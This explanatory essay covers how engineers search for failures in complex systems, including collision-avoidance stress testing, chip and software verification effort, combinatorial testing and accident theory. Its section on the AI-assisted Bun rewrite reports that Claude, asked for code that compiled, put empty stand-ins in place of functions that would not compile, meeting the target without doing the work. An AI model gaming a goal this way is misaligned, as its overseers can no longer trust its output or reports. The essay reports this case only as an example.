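# Testing complex systems for failure scenarios, and what it means for AI deployment

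## What does it mean to look for failure scenarios?

A failure scenario is a sequence of conditions and events in which a system causes harm or breaks one of its requirements. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors, medical devices or large computer programs look for these scenarios before the system goes into use, because otherwise users will encounter them. This work is called testing, stress testing or safety validation, among other names. Companies that build AI models now face a similar task, but the ideas behind it are older than those models and easier to see in a machine with a narrower purpose.

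### Two aircraft and a device

Airliners today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a device that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, advises the pilot to climb, descend or level off. It is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses its advice. When another aircraft approaches, TCAS first extends both flight paths forward at constant velocity. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it projects what would happen if its own pilot climbed or descended, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical room between the aircraft, then the gentlest instruction that still leaves enough. If both aircraft carry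 TCAS, the two devices exchange a message so that they do not send both aircraft the same way. A newer device, ACAS X, does the same job but replaces the hand-written rules with a large table, computed in advance, that scores each possible instruction.

Each of these steps is simple, but together with the pilots, sensors and other aircraft they form a complex system. Its parts interact, so nobody can predict its behaviour by studying them one at a time. For example, the exchange of messages works for two aircraft but can fail for three. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) simulated encounters between three aircraft, each carrying a prototype of ACAS X. Normally, an aircraft that receives contradictory messages from the other two stays level while they climb or descend around it. In some of the simulations, all three received contradictory messages. They then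 all got the same instruction, gained no vertical separation and kept closing on one another. The developers already knew of this rare problem, which comes from applying a rule for two aircraft to three.

People are part of the system too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the advice from TCAS. Katz and colleagues report that one factor was that TCAS projects a single expected future, which works poorly when people don't behave as projected. Fixing this is difficult because, they report, any change to the TCAS rules can have far-reaching and hard-to-predict effects on collision risk and the number of alerts.

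To say that the device has failed, engineers need a specification: a statement of what the system must and must not do, against which they can check it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write one for this case in temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time:

□ ¬ (d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

Here d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances between the aircraft in feet. The square means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The rule therefore says that the aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. In aviation, a breach of this rule is called a near mid-air collision. Because the rule forbids a bad event, a single flight path that breaks it refutes the claim that the device always follows the rule. A claim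 that something good will eventually happen is harder to refute, because it could still happen later.

A near mid-air collision is an example of a hazard. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. Two aircraft 400 feet apart at the same height are in such a state, but they usually miss each other. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision. Engineers count the hazard anyway because it happens more often than the accident and a simulator can detect it without modelling the shape of each aircraft.

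For example, Lee and colleagues found a failure scenario in a simulated encounter between two aircraft. The device on the first aircraft advised its pilot to climb. During the pilot's five-second reaction time, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the first aircraft began its climb from below the other one. The device then reversed its advice, but the pilot needed time to respond to that as well, and the near mid-air collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. No equipment had broken, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which shortened the time available, and the first one had changed its vertical course twice before any advice came. Lee and colleagues could rarely attribute a near-collision to a single cause.

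Engineers divide this checking into verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, whether by test, review, simulation or proof. Validation means checking that the system does what people need in the world, including where the specification is wrong or incomplete. Pezze and Young's software-testing textbook describes verification as comparing two descriptions with each other, and validation as comparing a description, or the running system, with actual needs. An avionics company that compares its code with the published logic of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, is doing verification. Validation includes asking whether pilots will still trust the device after a month of needless alerts. Such alerts became a bigger problem as air traffic grew, because the assumptions built into TCAS suited the traffic of the 1990s. Validation also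 includes asking whether 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically are the right thresholds for a near collision. Those distances were chosen for crewed aircraft, and researchers have since proposed smaller ones for small drones. Usage varies, and much of the research literature calls the whole search for failures "safety validation".

Coverage measures how much of the code, the inputs or the situations a set of tests has exercised. Counting lines of code would be a weak measure here, because a modest number of encounters might run nearly every line and still leave most combinations of speed, heading and timing untried. Corso and colleagues describe measures that apply to the situations themselves. One of them, dispersion, treats every possible encounter as a point in a space and finds the largest ball that fits in that space without touching a tested point. The ball marks the biggest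 gap in the tests, and its radius is the dispersion. Dispersion is hard to compute once an encounter has many variables, and it can be too pessimistic.

### Confirming and searching

People use "testing" for two rather different activities. An engineer can choose a situation the system should handle and confirm that it does, or start from a bad outcome and search for a sequence of events that leads to it.

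Scripted test flights mostly confirm that a system works as expected. During the development of ACAS X, crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two major rounds of flight tests. These flights exposed several performance issues and let the team check its simulators against reality. But the scripts allowed only encounters in which the aircraft would stay safely apart throughout, so they could hardly include the encounters that matter most.

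Simulation removes that limit, but most simulations still test expected conditions. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws many random encounters from a statistical model. Engineers fit the model to radar records, so rare situations seldom come up. ACAS X did better than TCAS in this kind of test. Lee and colleagues report that over about 75 million simulated encounters, the chance of a near mid-air collision was about 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X, a reduction of 17%. On a smaller set of encounters, the reduction was 54%. On another set, ACAS X also issued about half as many alerts as TCAS.

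Lee and colleagues then searched for failures in the same version of ACAS X. They ran two simulators side by side, identical except that one contained ACAS X and the other TCAS. A search program chose the random events in both, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. The reward was highest when the aircraft with ACAS X nearly collided while the aircraft with TCAS stayed apart. It was also higher for more likely events. The program started from 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best sequences of events from each. Of these 27,000 sequences, 28 ended in a near mid-air collision that TCAS avoided.

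In one of the scenarios, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS advised both pilots early enough, but ACAS X waited until there was no longer time to level off. ACAS X is designed to wait in part to reduce needless alerts, so the search had found a drawback of a feature that had seemed purely beneficial in the averages.

ACAS X is still safer than TCAS on average, though it has particular weaknesses that TCAS lacks. Lee and colleagues judged all 28 cases to be rare in actual flying, and when they swapped the roles of the two systems, they found 39 near-collisions that happened with TCAS and not with ACAS X. The figure of 28 in 27,000 is not a failure rate, because the program was steering towards failure. RTCA, the American body that sets standards for avionics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Random sampling could in principle have found the same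 weaknesses, but Lee and colleagues considered this extremely unlikely.

### What a passed test leaves open

A search that finds no failures does not show that a device is safe. The best-known argument for this comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, whose *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right. A tester can only sample, and a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concludes that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

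Dijkstra's remark was about a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, supplying inputs and checking outputs without looking inside, but people often quote it without that condition. In a later talk, *On the reliability of programs*, he explains that someone who looks inside and understands the structure can reason that if certain cases work, all the others must work too, and can then skip most of the tests. He hoped that for software the number of necessary tests would eventually fall to zero. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) goes further and urges programmers to develop each program together with the proof that it is correct.

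The remark has exceptions even for black boxes. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if the set of inputs is small enough. This isn't feasible for the collision avoidance device, because its inputs vary continuously and a scenario is a whole series of them, so the possibilities multiply with every second of flight.

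Engineers have had some success proving properties of collision-avoidance systems, under stated assumptions about how aircraft and pilots behave. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can also prove properties of small neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training, but that networks with millions or billions of these numbers are generally too large. For those, black-box testing is often the only option, and as Dijkstra remarked, testing can find bugs but can't prove there are none.

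In an experiment on an earlier version of ACAS X, Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. They could not say whether the other 82 had no path to such a collision or the program had failed to find one.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. In their notation, x is a series of disturbances, meaning everything around the device that it does not control, such as the other aircraft's manoeuvres. The function f(x) gives the resulting flight paths, ψ is the specification, and p(x) is how likely the disturbances are.

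Falsification is the search for any failure, meaning any x such that f(x) breaks ψ. It suits a designer who wants to discover unknown weaknesses. Its drawback is that failures are often too easy to find. For example, no advice will help if the other pilot dives at the last second, and the designer learns very little from a list of such cases.

Most-likely failure analysis therefore looks for the x with the highest p(x) among all those that break ψ. Lee and colleagues had this aim, so they gave their program a higher reward for likelier events. The result depends on the model behind p(x). For instance, their model left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so it overestimated how common sudden dives towards another aircraft are.

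Failure probability estimation measures how often the device fails, whatever the cause. It estimates P_fail, the probability that f(x) breaks ψ when x occurs as often as it does in the real environment. Regulators need a number of this kind. In aviation it is usually a risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the device divided by the probability without it. Modelling studies cited by Katz and colleagues estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and both pilots respond. When failures are rare, such as one in a billion encounters, plain random simulation needs billions of encounters for a reliable estimate.

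Succeeding at one of these tasks does not accomplish the others. A designer who has found 28 failure scenarios still does not know how often they will occur, and a regulator with an excellent estimate of the failure rate may not know what the next failure will look like. A safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, usually needs both kinds of knowledge.

Researchers have since applied Lee and colleagues' search method to self-driving cars and to large language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots. In an overview of the field, the Stanford AI Lab says it is still an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. Engineers have spent decades on that question for a device that chooses among a handful of instructions. An AI model that answers questions, writes software and acts on its users' behalf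 can fail in far more ways. Why does the search for failures take so much effort, and do the companies that build these models do enough of it?

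## How much of an engineering project goes into testing?

Engineers often say that most of the work on a complex system goes into finding out how it fails. Whether this is true depends on the field and on how the work is measured. Verification effort is the share of a project that goes into checking the system rather than designing and building it. It can be measured in calendar time, staff hours, money or lines of code, and these shares can differ widely within one project. If two engineers design a part for three months and ten engineers then test it for three months, testing takes half the calendar time but five sixths of the staff hours.

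### Computer chips

The chip industry has surveys on this question going back to 2002. Engineers describe a chip in code and check the code, mostly by simulation, before a factory makes anything, because a missed mistake usually means paying to make the chip again. Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and verifying chips, writes the questions for the current series of surveys and analyses the answers. A separate firm, Wilson Research Group, runs the surveys.

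Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people about their projects. Of these, 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits and 284 on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were running late.

Half is lower than many chip engineers would expect, because they usually quote 70%. Harry Foster, the engineer behind the survey, looked for the source of that number. In Siemens' *Part 4*, a blog post on the 2010 results, he complained that every verification paper he reviewed for conferences seemed to open with it, and that he knew of no credible study behind it. In Siemens' *Part 5*, a 2013 post on the next survey, he explained that engineers had read "seventy percent" so often that they would repeat it if he asked how much effort they spent on verification, so he asked several narrower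 questions instead. In Siemens' *Part 6*, he wrote that the data did not support 70%, and that he would still find it hard to put a number on the effort.

Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification* puts verification at an average of 46% of project time in 2007, 56% in both 2012 and 2014, and 55% in 2016, all well below 70%. Individual projects range from less than a fifth to more than four fifths. The share tends to be low for teams that assemble a chip from blocks they have already checked and high for teams that design mostly new blocks.

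The 70% figure reappeared with the 2022 survey. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, a trade-press article, reported that the share had held at about 70% since 2008, which doesn't match Foster's averages for those years. The article also says verification engineers spend 47% of their time on test planning and 13% on debugging, but Siemens' *Part 8*, Foster's own post on the survey, lists debugging as their largest task. SemiWiki may have misread the charts.

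Even if the 70% figure was accurate, it doesn't follow that verification has since shrunk to half. Up to 2022, the survey recruited people from industry mailing lists. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, it switched in 2024 to a company that supplies screened participants, so the results are no longer directly comparable with the earlier surveys. The new participants may work on different kinds of chips, so the average could change even if no project changed its practices. The 2026 figure also includes FPGAs, whose designers have often spent less time on verification, while the older averages leave them out. The records of the switch are also inconsistent, since Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) still describes a sample drawn from industry lists.

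Verification takes a larger share of a project's labour than of its time. In 2007, the average chip project had 7.8 design engineers and 4.8 verification engineers at its peak. By 2016, it had 10.5 and 11.6. The designers also spent 47% of their time on verification. Including that time, verification took about three quarters of all engineering labour in 2016 and, by the same calculation, about two thirds in 2007. These estimates are rough because they use peak numbers, and the two groups may peak at different times. But they suggest that "seventy percent" is about right for labour, though wrong for time. In the 2022 survey, the two groups were about equal in size, and it was not unusual for processor projects to have five verification engineers for each designer.

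Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in a high number. Foster, in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, reports that the company kept its own customer list out of the sample to avoid bias in its favour. Foster has also repeatedly refused to endorse the 70% figure, which makes the survey more credible. The larger weakness is that participants choose whether to answer and then estimate their own time. The published margins of error, two or three percentage points, don't cover the errors this can cause.

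All this checking still leaves a lot of faults. The survey tracks first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough to go into production. For chips with fixed circuits, the rate was 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) gives 14.4% for 2024 and 5% for 2026. The change in recruitment makes 2022 and 2024 harder to compare, but it can't explain the drop from 2024 to 2026, because Siemens used the same method in both years.

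A change in the kinds of project might explain some of it. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that more participants now work on processors and AI accelerators, and suggests that the hardest failures increasingly arise at the boundaries between parts that different teams have checked separately. Siemens says the data do not establish a cause. Some remakes also have little to do with missed logic errors. In 2020, the tuning of analog circuits was among the flaws reported in 41% of projects. Still, the industry spends half its time on verification and now almost never gets a chip right at the first attempt, so a large share of effort spent on testing is weak evidence that a product has been tested enough.

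### Ordinary software

In software, the best-known figure is a rule of thumb from the 1970s. Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360, a very large operating system that came out late and cost several times its estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) advised managers to spend a third of the schedule on planning, a sixth on coding, a quarter on testing the components and a quarter on testing the whole system. Testing thus gets half the schedule, three times as much as coding. Brooks found that few of the projects he examined had planned for that much testing, but most ended up spending half their time on it.

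Brooks based this on his own experience and on conversations with other managers, and he was giving advice about schedules, so it is weak evidence about staff hours. He also estimated that making a program fit for other people to use as part of a larger system multiplies its cost by nine. The extra cost covers documentation, handling a wider range of inputs and making the program work with others, as well as testing, so it doesn't measure testing alone, though people sometimes use it that way.

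Four decades later, *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) tracked the work of 2,443 software engineers over two and a half years. The engineers installed a plug-in in their code editors that recorded when they read or changed a file, whether the file held tests or product code, and when they ran tests. Most of them also estimated in advance how much of their time they would spend on testing.

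The developers thought they spent half of their time on testing, which is close to Brooks's rule, but they actually spent about a quarter. Around half of them did no testing in the editor, and most working sessions ended without anyone running a test.

A quarter is probably too low for software projects as a whole. Beller and colleagues deliberately left out manual testing, tests run from the command line, tests that a server runs automatically after each change, and the work of dedicated testers. A company with a separate testing department could spend much more than a quarter of its labour on testing while its programmers spent very little. Some of the programmers who said "half" may also have been counting this other work, which would make their estimates less wrong than they seem.

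The plug-in also sorted time by the type of file on the screen. If a test fails and a programmer spends the afternoon reading the product's code to find out why, the plug-in records that afternoon as ordinary programming. The chip survey counts such debugging as verification, and in 2016 chip verification engineers spent 39% of their time on it, more than on any other task. Some of the gap between a quarter for software and a half for chips therefore comes from these different definitions.

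The measurements also cast doubt on surveys in general. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (2021), a review of the research by It Will Never Work in Theory, argues that telling people to test more is pointless if they believe they already test enough, and that studies of testing will go wrong if they rely on skewed self-reports. The chip surveys also rely on self-reports, and if chip engineers exaggerated as much as these programmers did, verification would take closer to a quarter of their projects than half. The staff numbers make an error that large less likely, because it is harder to misremember how many verification engineers a project had than how it divided its hours.

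### Software that must not fail

Some programs get far more testing than this. SQLite, a small database engine built into phones, web browsers and many other products, has about 155,800 lines of code. Its developers report having 590 times as much test code, about 92 million lines. They run all their main tests on several kinds of computer before each release, and they don't regard a bug as fixed until they have added a test that would have caught it.

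The ratio of 590 greatly overstates the human effort. One of the four main test programs, TH3, is a conventional suite that exercises every branch in the core of the engine. It has just over a million lines, about seven times as many as SQLite itself. Another runs 7.2 million database queries on SQLite and on rival products and checks that the answers match. Those queries fill 1.12 gigabytes and probably account for most of the 92 million lines. A script can generate such queries in bulk, and the other databases supply the right answers, so nobody has to work them out by hand.

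Lines of code can also understate testing. SQLite has a fuzzer, a program that randomly changes queries and database files and looks for crashes. It starts from 336 example files and tries about 500 million cases a day. TH3 turns roughly 50,000 written tests into 2.4 million by varying their settings, and into about 248 million for the longer test run before a release. None of these figures measures hours of work. For the tests that people maintain as code, seven to one is a more sensible ratio than 590 to one, but a line of test code may take much less thought than a line of database code.

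seL4 is a kernel, the central part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do with the hardware. Its developers proved mathematically that the code meets its specification, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Gerwin Klein and the rest of the team put the design and programming at about 2.2 person-years and the proof at over 20. On those figures, about nine tenths of the effort went into verification, very little of which was testing in the usual sense.

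That share includes research that another team would not have to repeat. The developers were among the first to attempt such a proof for a whole kernel, and they spent about nine of the person-years on general tools and libraries for writing proofs. They estimated that with those tools, a similar kernel would need about six person-years of proof. Verification would then take roughly three quarters of the labour, about the same share as on a chip project in 2016. The kernel is also small, at under 10,000 lines, and its designers shaped it to make a proof feasible. Few companies would pay to verify a program of a million lines this way.

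### When AI writes the code

All of these figures come from projects in which people wrote the code. If AI makes code easy to write but checking it stays hard, a larger share of the work should go into checking. One large project from 2026 gives some idea of what happens.

Bun is a widely used program that runs code written in JavaScript and TypeScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with up to 64 copies running at a time. Sumner puts the computing cost at around $165,000 and thinks the job would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project favorably. But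 the new version is in use. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, found the names of 563 of the new Rust files in a copy of Anthropic's coding tool.

Writing the first draft was quick. Sumner's log shows about 796,000 new lines on the first day of writing, and he says none of the code worked yet. Most of the remaining time went into making it work. The copies of Claude fixed about 16,000 Rust compiler errors, got the program to start, and then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. It took several more days to pass every test on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

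Checking also took up much of the AI labour. For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same block of memory twice.

Ten of the eleven days went into both checking and construction. Much of the work was construction, such as dividing the program into about 100 packages, filling in missing pieces and tidying up. Sumner doesn't break down the cost into writing, reviewing and repairing, so the share that went into verification is unknown.

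The project also depended on earlier work on testing. Bun already had a suite of 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million individual checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could run on the new version without changes, and the copies of Claude used it as a guide to what the finished program had to do. The $165,000 doesn't include the cost of building the suite. A team that used AI to write an entirely new product would have no such suite and no older version to compare with, so it would have to work out much more of the specification itself.

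Someone also had to watch how the AI met its targets. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile. He changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. Before accepting the finished version, he checked for himself that the tests were running and hadn't been skipped.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks Sumner trusted the tests too much. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the old version had so many bugs if the test suite was good enough to catch everything. He argues that the main way to get rid of bugs, whatever the language, is to spend engineering time finding them. Sumner's own count supports Kelley's point about the tests. The new version fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release, so the suite had missed them.

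Testing the rewrite was easier, though, because the suite only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, which it could do fairly well without showing that either was free of bugs. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known new faults, all since fixed. One arose because a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the program worked for its developers but failed for some users. After accepting the rewrite, Sumner's team put it through 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuously fuzzing the parts that read code and data files. The fuzzing ran those parts 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes.

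AI can also reduce the effort checking takes. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 chip survey already used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, mainly for debugging, writing tests and measuring coverage, though only 9% had integrated it broadly. If AI speeds up checking as much as it speeds up writing, checking's share of the effort need not change.

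### Where "most" is true

It is fair to say that testing or verification takes most of the labour in large chip projects with many new parts, and in software that has to come with a proof. The seL4 figures support this for software, even after subtracting a generous allowance for research. The same is very likely true of SQLite, but its developers' figures count lines of code and test runs, which don't measure labour.

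Testing takes up about half the schedule of a typical chip project, and planning for about half was sound advice for large software projects in the 1970s. An ordinary programmer spends about a quarter of the working day on tests, and often much less. The share for software companies as a whole is uncertain because the best measurements leave out dedicated testers and automated testing.

The claim is weaker if it is only about finding failures, because chip engineers spend much of their verification time tracing the causes of failures they have already found. If designers spend the same share of their verification time on debugging as verification engineers do, finding failures, including planning and building the tests, still took a little under half of all engineering labour in 2016, even though it adds no features to the product.

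## Why does finding failures take more work than designing the system?

Engineers can design a system by finding one arrangement of parts that works, but to show that it is safe, they have to rule out harm in every situation it could encounter. There are usually far more of these situations than parts.

### One design, every situation

A simple circuit that adds two 64-bit whole numbers is easy to design. The designer works out one stage that adds two binary digits and a carry from the stage before, then repeats it 64 times. But the circuit accepts 2¹²⁸ different pairs of numbers, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, close to a trillion times the age of the universe. Making each number one bit longer adds only one more stage to the design but quadruples the number of cases to test.

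Engineers can verify an adder without testing every possible input. Each stage has only three inputs and therefore eight cases, so an engineer can check those cases and the wiring between stages, then reason that the whole circuit is right. Dijkstra described this shortcut, which depends on looking inside the mechanism, but the seL4 proof showed that such reasoning can take more work than the design.

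Most systems are also much less regular than an adder, and some, such as AI models that accept free text, have no practical limit on their inputs. When testers can't use a system's structure to avoid checking every input, they have to test a sample, and from that they can only estimate how often failures happen, within statistical limits.

### Failures that need several conditions

Many failures need two or more conditions at once, so a small set of tests can include every value of every input and still miss them. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who tried each of those settings separately would have missed the failure.

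A device with 20 on/off settings has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A tester who only wants to catch failures that depend on two settings needs far fewer tests. There are 190 pairs of settings, and each pair has four on/off combinations, for a total of 760. Each test covers 190 of these, one per pair, and eight well-chosen tests cover them all.

The eight tests are easy to construct. In the first, every setting is off. Each setting is on in exactly four of the other seven, and no two settings are on in the same four. This is possible for 20 settings because there are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven. The eight tests then cover all four on/off combinations of any two settings. Both are off in the first test. Both are on in at least one other, because two groups of four tests chosen from seven must overlap. And because the two groups are the same size but not identical,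 each setting is on in some test where the other is off.

Testers call this pairwise testing, and a table of such tests a covering array. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) gives the general rule for on/off settings, under which seven tests are enough for up to 15 settings and eight for up to 35.

The same eight tests miss some combinations of three settings. With 20 settings, there are always two that are on together in only one of the tests. Any third setting is either on or off in that test, so the tests never try the other option with those two on, and they miss any failure that requires it. Covering every combination of three settings takes 18 tests. Mathematicians have known how to do it with 18 since at least 1993, but they didn't know whether 17 might be enough until Hiess and Kampel proved that it isn't, using a computer search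 that ran for almost 512 days. Here too, finding 18 tests that work was much easier than ruling out the huge number of possible sets of 17.

Kuhn and other researchers have measured how many conditions it takes to trigger real failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with medical device recalls and bug reports for a web browser and a web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) adds network security software and the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS, though researchers had planted the TCAS faults. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by no more than a given number of conditions.

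| System | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS (planted faults) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

No failure needed more than six conditions, possibly because programs rarely make decisions that depend on many things at once. Kuhn and colleagues counted 7,685 branching statements in the software of two aircraft models, and 94% depended on only one or two variables, although one statement depended on 19.

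Testers can therefore ignore most of the million combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing every combination of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", though it says this can't guarantee finding every fault. But the number of tests still grows quickly, roughly as vᵗ log n, where n is the number of inputs, v is the number of values each can take and t is the number of conditions to combine. Adding inputs adds relatively few tests, but raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v. For a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that covering every combination of four would take about 20,000 tests. By the same reasoning, covering every combination of six would take about two million.

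The figures are also biased because they cover only failures that somebody noticed and reported in enough detail. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls were detailed enough to include. A fault that takes ten conditions to trigger could be present in the same products without anyone having encountered it. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that as engineers remove the easy faults, the remaining ones take more conditions to trigger.

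But the medical figures also suggest that too little testing explains some failures better than the number of combinations does. The devices were already on the market, and a single condition was enough to cause two thirds of the failures. A tester who had tried every value once and checked the results should have caught those.

Testing combinations of settings can also miss failures that depend on the order of events or how long the system has been running. Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, cites an analysis of NASA missions in which 20% to 40% of software faults caused failures only some of the time, even with the same inputs. Other faults appear only after a system has run for a long time. In 1991, an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. An error in its tracking calculation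 grew the longer it ran, so a short test would have missed the problem whatever the settings. After more than 100 hours, the system was looking for the missile in the wrong place.

Then someone has to decide whether each result is right. Engineers call this the oracle problem, and Kuhn and colleagues consider it the most glaring difficulty in the method, because a thousand inputs are of little use to a tester who doesn't know what the outputs should be. The easiest solution is to look only for crashes, but this misses wrong answers. Programmers can also write checks into the code that raise an alarm when a value breaks a rule. In one trial on smart cards, this found 80% to 90% of the errors. A third option is to build a separate model that predicts the right output, but then the testers have to design a second system, which can also contain mistakes.

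### Working parts that fail together

A system with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts that could interact, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Good designers keep the parts in most of those pairs from affecting each other, but someone has to check that they succeeded. Roltsch notes that parts which seem mature and low-risk can still cause trouble once engineers combine them. Two theories of why this happens have shaped the study of accidents, and they disagree about what engineers can do.

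The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators had stopped. The backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested that it had shut. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The plant could have survived any one of these problems. Perrow argued that such accidents come from two properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast that nobody has time to step in. Perrow considered accidents inevitable, even if rare, in systems with both properties. He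 also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact, and concluded that societies should give up nuclear power.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees that interactions cause accidents and that software has made them more common. But Perrow's accidents begin with several small failures, and Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident may need none. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. According to the most likely explanation, the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded, its sensors registered the jolt as a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines while the lander was still well above the ground. Designers expected the sensors to produce such signals, and the software did what its programmers had written, so making either part more reliable would not have helped.

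Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers should state what the system must never do, such as cut its engines before landing, and then make sure the design, the operators and the managers can together prevent it. She faults Perrow for assuming that engineers rely mainly on backup parts. In her view, accidents aren't inevitable, because engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling.

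A defender of Perrow could answer that engineers can only control the interactions they have thought of, and that his theory is about the ones they haven't. Past accidents can't easily settle this, because an accident that was avoidable in hindsight may not have been foreseeable, and a plant with a clean record may just not have had its accident yet. Leveson's approach is more useful to engineers building a system because it gives them something to check, while Perrow's is a better guide to how confident they should be afterwards. On either account, engineers have to examine the assembled system, including the people who run it, as well as test the parts separately.

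### The specification can be wrong

A part can also meet its specification and still cause an accident because the specification is wrong. This is how Europe lost the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to a piece of software that the rocket didn't need (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement. One sent data to the main computer, and the other was a backup. The engineers had taken the design almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The units' software included a routine that aligned them before launch. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in the last few seconds. The crew had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need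 the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

The routine calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 never came near that limit in the first 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large and caused an error in the standby unit's software. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, so the standby unit shut down. The active unit was running the same software on much the same data, and shut down less than a tenth of a second later.

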